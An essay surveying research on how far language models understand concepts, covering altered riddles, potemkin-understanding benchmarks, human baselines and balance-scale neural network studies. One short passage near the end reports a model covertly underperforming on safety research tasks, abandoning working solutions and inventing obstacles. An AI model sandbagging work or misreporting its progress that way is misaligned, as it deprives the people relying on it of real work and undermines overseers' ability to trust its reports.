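Newer models still make these errors. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The team gave original and altered riddles to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

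| | Real riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

On average, models got 68% of all the items right and people got 66%, but their patterns of results were almost entirely opposite. In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models supplied a trick that the question did not need. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning would not easily explain that reversal.

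The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, while the models had often memorised the original. A person who knows the cowboy joke well might also answer "the horse" to the altered version. The models did respond to the change to some extent, treating 83% of the real riddles as having a trick but only 50% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer when it should have, and got 91% right overall. The team ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, so the figures do not show how well the models do with it turned on.

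Extended reasoning probably helps. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models without it did worst on disguised versions of classic probability problems. One item altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant should switch doors, so that switching became the wrong choice. Several models still recommended switching.

A model can reason correctly and still give a remembered answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) reversed mathematical problems so that the solver had to find a different quantity. One model correctly worked out that the new answer was −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − 1 is 20, and answered 20, which was the solution to the original problem. An ordinary subtraction error would have been unlikely to produce exactly that number. Models repeated original answers more often on older benchmarks than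 on newer ones, as we would expect if the older problems had been in their training data.

These dramatic examples can exaggerate how much models depend on familiar material. In *MemoReason* (2026), researchers replaced the real people, places and other entities in documents with invented ones, then asked models to reason about the new text. All nine models did worse when the change also altered the correct answer. But the significant drops on arithmetic questions were only about 5 to 7 percentage points, and when the correct answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse overall. The models could evidently still do most of the reasoning after the change. Researchers can alter moral dilemmas similarly, although the correct answer is then harder to establish.

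### A model that ignored its instructions

A model can also rely on patterns in data from a later stage of training. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training an existing language model on records of people's choices in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than many specialised psychological models, and Binz and colleagues took this as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

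Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the description of each task with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. If Centaur had followed the instruction, its predictions would have stopped resembling people's choices. Its predictions became less accurate, but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks they tested. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions but uses superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice.

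The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text still recorded what participants had done earlier in the task. If someone has just chosen another letter, a sensible forecaster would ignore a rule that the person is plainly not following. Liu and Ding's more extreme test avoids this problem by removing everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. On those tasks, at least, a model can fit people's behaviour well without grasping what they were trying to do.

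### When training text contradicts itself

Web text contains both popular falsehoods and their corrections, so it matters which a model tends to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others.

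When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution and spread the rest over all the possible errors. When the errors followed a single false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model did not favour it. Krestnikov got nearly the same result when he tested models up to 35 times as large on problems they had not seen in training. These models must therefore have learned to apply the false rule to new problems, and not just memorised wrong answers.

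"Repetition" is too simple a description of what a model takes from its training text. A model that has learned a consistent false rule would make the same kind of error on problem after problem, much like a pupil with a subtraction bug. The error would come from the text, but it would also reveal a procedure the model was following. Popular misconceptions might survive training better than careless slips because slips differ from one writer to the next. If so, models and students could share some mistakes because the models learned them from people.

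Krestnikov's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. A common one is pair accuracy, which is how often a model rates the correct answer above one particular wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. Its pair accuracy is 100%, even though the wrong answers together are as likely as the correct one. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 90%, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. An earlier version of the paper treated the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that models favour the truth when errors follow many rules, a claim Krestnikov has since withdrawn.

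The remaining result also has limits. In one experiment, a different false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct answer did get more than half of the probability in that case, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. All the models were also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, which learn from much more varied text.

### People's errors follow frequency too

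Frequency and prior belief also affect people, but we don't usually conclude from this that they lack understanding. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. People also make a version of the altered-puzzle error. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that when they asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answered "two", despite knowing that the ark was Noah's.

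Word frequency can affect people and models to a similar degree. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared the words that people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced in a verbal fluency test, which involves listing words that begin with a given letter. For both, frequency was the best predictor of which words came up, and its effect was about equally strong. But this test has no wrong answers of the kind at issue here, so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

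*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) is more relevant because it covers everyday reasoning problems. People were more likely to solve a problem when a model favoured the right answer more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for how common the wording was. A typical increase in a model's preference was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in human accuracy, while the two measures of wording each had an effect of less than 1 point. Some of the same problems are therefore hard for both models and people for reasons that simple word statistics do not capture.

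A solver can thus be sensitive to frequency and still understand in the working sense, as long as its process also responds to what makes an answer right. Claude 3 decoded some rare ciphers well but did better on rot-13, so it probably had a fairly general method as well as a memory of the common case. By contrast, GPT-4's accuracy was under 3% on 22 of the 25 possible shifts when it had to answer without working in steps, so its apparent skill barely extended beyond the familiar cases.

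## The view that models misunderstand concepts in ways people do not

A person who can decode a message shifted by 13 letters can almost certainly decode one shifted by 10, so an examiner needs to test only one. Testing only a shift of 13 would have misled an examiner about GPT-4, which often succeeded with that shift but hardly ever with a shift of 10. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem affects every human exam that developers use as a benchmark, such as school exams and mathematics competitions. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It works on people because they tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way might pass.

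### Why a short exam can test a person

Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will define it wrongly, write poems with a middle line one syllable too long, and reject real haikus. All these mistakes follow from one belief, so a single question is enough to reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may be haikus. An interpretation, f, labels each string 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A person who classifies every string in a keystone correctly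 must therefore understand the concept.

Suppose that people only ever had two interpretations, 5-7-5 and 5-8-5. The table shows how people with each interpretation, and a hypothetical model, would judge four strings.

| Interpretation | "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
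| A hypothetical model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any of the first three strings would be a keystone, because the two human interpretations disagree about it. The model judges all three correctly but then accepts a poem with only four syllables in its first line. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. The 4-7-5 poem is a potemkin because the model gets it wrong despite passing the keystone.

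This argument depends almost entirely on the restriction to F_h. If X contained 20 strings and any interpretation were possible, there would be 2^20 interpretations, or about a million. A solver who judged five strings correctly could still hold any of 2^15, or 32,768, interpretations, and all but one of those would be wrong. The exam proves understanding only if F_h excludes the other 32,767. Diagnosing bugs in children's subtraction depends on a similar assumption.

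The proof carries over to models if F_l contains no interpretation that F_h lacks. (Mancoridis and colleagues require the two sets to be equal, which is more than the proof needs.) If F_l does contain extra interpretations, the exam is not guaranteed to expose all of them, though it would expose some. A model that accepted every poem, for instance, would fail because it would be wrong about the 5-8-5 poem.

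Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's score predicts its performance on other questions of the same kind. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample. They object to inferring that the model can also use the concepts elsewhere, though that ability is usually why people care about the score.

### The benchmark

To look for potemkins, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define every concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

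- In classification, a model judged whether an example fitted the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games devised by economics PhD students and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In generation, it produced an example under constraints. It might have to write about friendship using dialogue and the word "gravity", or illustrate two biases while avoiding a third.
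- In editing, it changed or completed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. One haiku began with a blank followed by "man", so the model had to supply four syllables.

GPT-4o failed on that haiku after defining the form correctly. It also explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then completed a verse with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

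The potemkin rate is the share of such questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues report overall rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The overall classification rate in the conference version is 0.44, but the figures there for individual models average 0.55.

The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. Generation and editing have no comparable chance level, so their rates of 0.40 mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. There is a reasonable case for doubling, because if a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, twice its error rate would be the share it had guessed.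 But doubling makes classification look like the models' worst task, when it produced the fewest errors.

The overall figures also don't show the large differences between subjects. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
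| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Game theory has the lowest figure for classification and by far the highest for generation. Some of its generation tasks are hard even for someone who understands the concept. One asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs, perhaps with no number repeated, that has an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A model could fail by losing track of the payoffs, just as it could fail the shuffled-alphabet puzzles by miscounting. The samples are also small, with each model attempting at most nine of these tasks. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of theirs.

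### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails to use a concept may have a stable misunderstanding, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it may treat the concept differently from one task to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether that output was an example of the concept. A model with a stable misunderstanding should give consistent answers even when they are wrong.

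The researchers doubled the rate of disagreement to get an incoherence score. (This differs from error-incoherence, which concerns repeated attempts at the same question.) The average score was 0.22, so a model's two answers disagreed about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than the 1.0 expected if it had answered the second question at random.

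Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than the models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 for inconsistency and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing questions wrong, so many of its errors may have come from stable misunderstandings or from the difficulty of the tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a model asked for an example can choose an easy one.

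The researchers also devised a test that needs no human grading. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Whenever the model answered correctly, they had it write five more questions on the same concept and answer them. They also had it write a subtly wrong version of each answer, then asked it in separate queries to grade the original and the altered version. Any grade other than the expected one counted as a potemkin.

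In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, A and B, in which A's father's grandfather was the brother of B's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that A and B were third cousins, but graded that answer as wrong.

The average rate was 0.62, again after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be mistaken, and the test misses cases where a model accepts a bad answer. That reasoning supports a lower bound of 31%, the share of grades that were not as expected, not 62%. They also treat every mistake as a failure to understand the concept, although the cousin example could just as well be a slip in counting generations.

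The two tests seem to measure different weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest incoherence scores but the lowest and third-lowest rates on the automated test. The reverse was true of o3-mini, which had an incoherence score of 0.03 and a rate of 0.66.

### The missing human baseline

People can also define things they can't use. A student may memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium for an exam and be unable to find one in a new game. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* similarly notes that exams don't always reflect students' true abilities and favour people who are good at exams. If this is common for a concept, its definition is not a keystone. A model that defined the concept and then misused it would be making an error that people also make, which would not show that F_l is wider than F_h.

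Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times, so they simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions.

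The paper describes the improvement as modest, but the share doubled, and ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A solver with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 39% of the time. The result shows that passing a longer exam of this kind still can't guarantee good performance, but not that models which pass it are usually wrong.

The researchers answer the objection that people might also find the tasks too hard by giving examples of errors that they think no one who understood the concept would make. The example of "out" and "soft" is persuasive, but they chose these examples to make the point, so we can't tell from them how many of the other errors were similar. A proper comparison would involve asking people for the same definitions, then giving the same tasks to those who defined the concepts correctly. The researchers recruited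 economics students and psychologists to write and label test items, but did not report how well people did on the test. Even knowing how often the three psychologists who labelled each Reddit post disagreed would provide a useful rough guide, since it would show how often an expert departs from the majority.

*CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on the same questions. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 participants thought so, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The researchers chose this case for its unusually large gap, and the models' answer is sensible. It is within the range of human interpretations, but it was much less common among people. Examiners also usually rely on which misunderstandings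 are common, since someone could have almost any misunderstanding.

The formal framework also does not allow for slips. It assigns a solver one fixed judgement on each string, and a single wrong judgement means that f is not f*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable does not understand haikus. VanLehn had to separate slips from bugs before he could draw conclusions about pupils' subtraction, and researchers cannot do the same for models with only one answer to each question.

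### Tests on newer models

The seven models in the original benchmark are now old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of its 32 concepts on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to define the rule by writing a program that applies it. It also had to classify five pairs of grids as following the rule or not, generate a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

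The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Beger and colleagues emphasise that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is less revealing than it sounds, because a correct program gives correct answers, so a wrong answer should nearly always contradict it. A more useful measure is how often a model went wrong after writing a correct program, which is close to the original potemkin rate. The table gives that figure for all five models together, without doubling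 it.

| Task | Public puzzles, % wrong | New puzzles, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a pair | 7 | 19 |
| Generating a pair | 16 | 40 |
| Working backwards | 10 | 30 |

On the public puzzles, these rates are well below the 28% and 40% that Mancoridis and colleagues found for classification and generation. The concepts and tasks are too different to show how much of the difference is due to better models, and some models had probably seen the public puzzles in training. On the new puzzles, generation failed as often as it had in the original benchmark. But the figures for the new puzzles come from only 128 programs, which counted as correct if they worked on the puzzle's own examples. About half of these programs failed on further examples, so some models had probably misread the rule from the start.

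Slips seem to account for some of the failures. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and gave it ten new versions of each puzzle's tasks. It failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles, but passed all five tasks in 70% of the versions. A model that had misunderstood the rules would not have succeeded so often. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better when it could reason first, passing all five tasks on 38% of the public puzzles, compared with 22% without reasoning.

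The study still had no matched human baseline. Team members checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle, but did not measure how people performed on the other tasks. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the faulty pairs that used wrong answers people had given or designed, a far higher share than for most faulty pairs made by computer. This may be because models and people are misled in similar ways, or simply because human mistakes are closer to the right answer.

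Other recent work also finds smaller gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge a proposed answer with how well they list all the acceptable answers. On algorithmic problems, the listing score was 0.26 below the judging score for GPT-5.1 but only 0.08 below it for a Claude Opus model. Both models still had a large gap on code. People usually find it easier to recognise answers than to list them, so such a gap need not be a potemkin. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tests AI agents in Minecraft, reports that the best models are rapidly improving at applying general knowledge.

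### Why a human exam needs new validation

The formal argument holds at any potemkin rate, including zero. Before an exam designed for people can count as evidence of a model's understanding, someone has to check what models that pass it can do. Even if the next model never misused a concept it had defined correctly, researchers would know this only from testing its use of the concepts as well as its definitions. They could not infer it from the fact that people who give good definitions can usually apply them, because that is evidence about people.

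One such check does not settle the matter for every model. Mancoridis and colleagues define F_l as the set of interpretations open to any possible language model, so a potemkin in one model makes F_l wider than F_h for all of them. In practice, the interpretations that matter are those open to the model being tested. On the public grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 misclassified about 3% of the pairs after writing a correct program, and MiniMax M2.5 misclassified about 17%. So a correct program was much better evidence that GPT-5.4 could recognise the rule than that MiniMax M2.5 could.

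## The view that answers alone cannot identify the process that produced them

Even a very long exam may leave it unclear how a solver reached its answers. A balance scale tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance, but some older children add the two numbers instead of multiplying them. In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) consider problems with one to five weights at one of five distances on each side. There are 625 such problems, and adding gives the wrong answer on only 52 of them. A child who added would give the same answers as one who multiplied on the other 573, and would score about 92% on the full set.

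Different processes can produce the same errors, so the available evidence can fit more than one explanation. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. One process can also produce different errors under different conditions, as when a pupil solves a problem on paper and then fails a similar one in her head.

More questions can help only if they include some of the 52 problems on which adding fails. Someone has to think of the rival process before choosing an item that exposes it. According to Dandurand and Shultz, researchers routinely ignored the addition rule in computer models and many older experiments. A solver that got 80% of a mixed set right could be mistaken for one that had mastered the task.

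### A network that seemed to pass through children's stages

In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland built a small neural network that learned from examples to predict whether, and which way, a balance scale would tip. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes the network's design. Twenty input units represented the weights and distances on the two sides. They fed four hidden units, two for weight and two for distance, which fed one output unit for each side of the scale. If the two outputs were close, the researchers counted the answer as "balance".

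McClelland trained the network on all 625 problems, plus nine extra copies of each of the 125 in which the distances were equal. He added the copies to make the network rely on weight first, because he assumed that children seldom see scales on which the distance varies. He gave the network no rules, but it first answered like a child using Siegler's Rule I, who considers only weight, and later like one using Rule II, who also considers distance when the weights are equal. If a network without rules can pass through the same stages as children, the stages are poor evidence that children follow rules.

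Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas checked the resemblance in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). Siegler had matched each child's answers to the closest rule, with an arbitrary limit on how many mismatches to allow. Latent class analysis instead estimates how many groups the solvers fall into, how large each group is, and how likely its members are to give each answer to each item. It treats answers within a group as independent, so the probability of a whole pattern of answers r₁, r₂, …, rₙ is

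P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c),

where the sum runs over the groups, c. Researchers then compare these predictions with how often each pattern really occurs.

Suppose that 60% of children use Rule I, 40% use Rule II, and every child slips on 5% of items. On distance items, Rule I gives the wrong answer and Rule II the right one. We would then expect 49% of the children to get none of four such items right, 33% to get all four, and only 1.4% to get exactly two. If 20% of real children got exactly two right, these two groups would not account for the result. There might be a third group, or the children might differ only in degree.

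Jansen and van der Maas found that latent class models fitted the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Some of the groups these models identified followed rules that Siegler had not proposed, and no group used the correct rule. But the models did not fit the answers of McClelland's network, which suggested that the network appeared to follow rules only under Siegler's looser scoring.

Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, used a different kind of network, which adds hidden units as it learns. They reported that it fit children's behaviour better than earlier models had. Philip Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues then tested such networks in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007). Latent class analysis showed that the networks acquired some human rules, which Jansen and colleagues identify as Rules I and II and the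 addition rule. But the networks also acquired rules that nobody had seen in people, and they seemed unable to master torque, the product of weight and distance.

### Disputes over the strange rules and torque

Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, replied that the strange rules might come from the statistical method, latent class analysis. They argued that it tends to find small, unreliable groups, which researchers should discount. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007), in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, ran new simulations in which the method detected small groups reliably. They also pointed out that Siegler's scoring resembles a very restricted form of latent class analysis, so returning to it would be no improvement.

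Both sides seem to have been partly right. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes a later simulation in which latent class analysis found the correct number of groups and assigned solvers to them correctly. But when a group had only about 20 members, the estimates of how they answered each item were imprecise. A small group of networks with unusual answers may therefore be real even if researchers have misidentified the rule behind those answers.

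The difficulty with torque problems depended on training. Dandurand and Shultz trained a network mostly on problems with equal distances, so it rarely saw any of the 52 problems on which adding fails. It did well on problems that adding can solve and badly on the rest. They then gave a second network a ready-made function for comparing torques, along with 25 of the 52 problems, and trained a third network to detect when the first one's answers were reliable. The combined system solved over 90% of the remaining 27 problems.

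This does not show that a network can discover the rule, since the researchers supplied the multiplication. They defend the choice by arguing that most people who know about torque learned it at school. Their earlier work answers Quinlan and colleagues better, because those networks learned the rule from examples alone once the training included enough of the hard problems. A network's failure on torque problems may therefore reflect the examples it saw rather than a limit on what networks can learn. However, the earlier networks did not go through the first three stages that children do.

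### Gradual change that can look like a new rule

Schapiro and McClelland questioned latent class analysis because it assumes that solvers fall into separate groups. If children's sensitivity to distance grows gradually, the analysis may impose groups that don't exist. Schapiro and McClelland instead examined individual answer patterns from 314 children whom Jansen and van der Maas had tested in 2001.

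One part of that test used a series of distance items in which the gap between the two distances gradually grew and then shrank again. Some children began to take distance into account as the gap grew. A child who had adopted a new rule might keep using it to the end, or drop it at a smaller gap than the one at which she started. Jansen and van der Maas treated both patterns as signs of an abrupt change. A child who just found large gaps easier to notice should start and stop considering distance at the same gap.

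McClelland's original network produced neither sign of abrupt change in 560 test sessions. Schapiro and McClelland then added random noise to its units and made its attention to weight and distance adjust in response to its answers, without feedback on which were right. The table compares the extended network with the children.

| Pattern as the gap grows and then shrinks | Children, % | Extended network, % |
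|---|---|---|
| Starts using distance and continues to the end | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Stops at a smaller gap than it started | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Starts and stops at the same gap | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The extended network produces the first two patterns without explicit rules, so those patterns can't prove that a solver has adopted a rule. A program by van Rijn and colleagues with explicit rules can also produce all three patterns. Schapiro and McClelland note that nobody had shown whether the program could produce them as often as children do.

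Their network reproduced large changes less well. The children also took a short test before and after this series, on which a score of 1 fitted Rule I and a score of 4 fitted Rule II. Of those who scored 1 the first time, 13% scored 4 the second time, compared with about 1% of the network's sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may have used explicit rules. They had added the noise and adjustable attention to account for patterns they already knew, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

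A similar dispute arose over children who say "goed". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs, starting with ten common ones, most of them irregular, and then adding about 400 more, most of them regular. The network first got the irregular verbs right and then began adding "-ed" to some of them, although nobody had given it a rule for the ending. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the errors came from the sudden addition of so many regular verbs, and that children experience no such jump. The network also made errors unlike a child's, such as "membled" for "mailed". Its results showed that overregularisation can occur without an explicit rule, but they did not establish that children use no such rule.

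### Following a rule and complying with one

A falling stone complies with the law of gravity without consulting it. In 1989 the psychologist Hayne Reese proposed criteria for deciding when a person is following a rule and not just behaving as the rule would predict. Jansen and colleagues discuss six of them:

- The solver's answers match those that the rule predicts.
- The same pattern appears in different parts of the test.
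- The solver changes abruptly from one rule to another.
- The solver shows awareness of using the rule, for example by stating it.
- Other behaviour, such as response times, also fits the rule.
- The solver uses the rule on other tasks.

Response times can reveal parts of a process that the answers don't. A child following Rule II ignores distance whenever the weights differ. But children whose answers fitted Rule II took unexpectedly long on items where one side had more weight and the other had its weight farther out. They had probably noticed the distances, even though they answered as if they hadn't. Schapiro and McClelland likewise concede that a network could give the same answers as a child who adds, but not predict the child's response times.

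Jansen and colleagues conclude that Rule I meets all the criteria. This goes beyond their evidence, because they set aside whether children are aware of the rule and say that its use on other tasks needs more research. They make a good case on the remaining criteria.

The conditions of a test may affect which process children use. Hofman and colleagues compared 779 children who took the usual paper test with 808 who played an online version with a 20-second time limit, feedback and rewards. On paper, most children's answers fitted known rules. Online, the analysis found four groups, none of which matched a known rule. The online players also did better when the difference in torque was larger, as expected if they were combining the two cues in a graded way. But they were younger on average and some had practised a lot, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the test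 conditions.

### Strange errors and fair comparisons

Quinlan and colleagues had good reason to count unfamiliar rules against the networks, because the networks were meant to explain how children think. However, an unfamiliar error alone does not show that a system lacks an ability.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made this case in *Performance vs. competence in human-machine comparisons* (2020). A machine may fail where a person succeeds because the two face different constraints, so Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons that equalise those constraints. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that psychologists commonly excuse human failures as the result of limited memory or attention, while sceptics usually apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models only to discount their successes.

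Millière and Rathkopf call this one-sidedness a sign of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards to judge a system that may work differently. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a system that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. They cite a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

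The examples may have taught the models something about the task, but people's training taught them about it too. Comparing trained people with models that had seen no examples was unfair.

A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Huginn, an experimental language model, can process a question internally for a variable number of steps before it answers. One test sentence, with a word left out, described someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, then had to get larger jars because something was too big. Huginn favoured "jars" as the missing word when it ran for few steps, and the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran for more. The model and the question were the same both times, so the first answer was poor evidence of what the model could do.

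Sometimes one process inside a model interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with it. Its performance improved later in training, when it lost the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the earlier errors might reasonably have concluded that the network had just memorised sums.

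Another form of anthropocentric bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be general. Researchers can easily overestimate how much a task depends on one mechanism. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks, although earlier work had suggested they were. Researchers may also expect machines to be almost perfect while overlooking people's mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this inflated view of human ability "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner.

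Anyone could use these arguments to excuse any failure if the excuse didn't have to be tested. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require evidence that the supposed obstacle lowers performance and that it is separate from the ability in question. The altered puzzles of Malek and colleagues come close to meeting this standard, because models did better without the familiar wording. The error still matters, though, because understanding in the working sense has to hold up on changed cases, and a model that falls back on a remembered answer whenever the wording is familiar doesn't fully meet that condition.

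Some failures may be deliberate. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for the process directly by examining what a network's units respond to and what happens when they alter those units. This is especially useful when a system makes no errors. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task*, trained a network until it got all 625 problems right, so its answers matched those of a person who multiplies weight by distance.

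Dawson and Zimmerman measured the total signal that reached each of the network's four hidden units. These totals correlated more strongly with the difference between the sums of weight and distance on the two sides of the balance (0.92 to 0.97, ignoring sign) than with the difference in torque (0.87 to 0.92). They concluded that the units were adding weight and distance.

The comparison could hardly have come out differently, whatever the network had learned. Each hidden unit adds up the signals from its inputs, which represent weight and distance separately, before producing its output. Across the 625 problems, the difference in sums and the difference in torque have a correlation of 0.95. It follows mathematically that the correlation of any such total with the difference in torque must be 0.95 times its correlation with the difference in sums.

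Dawson and Zimmerman also claimed that the addition rule gives the right answer to every problem, but it fails on the 52 problems that Dandurand and Shultz identified. Dawson and Zimmerman's network got those right too, so it must have done more than compare sums. It probably combined its units, each of which responded only to a limited range of totals. The network could give the same answers as multiplication even though none of its units multiplied.

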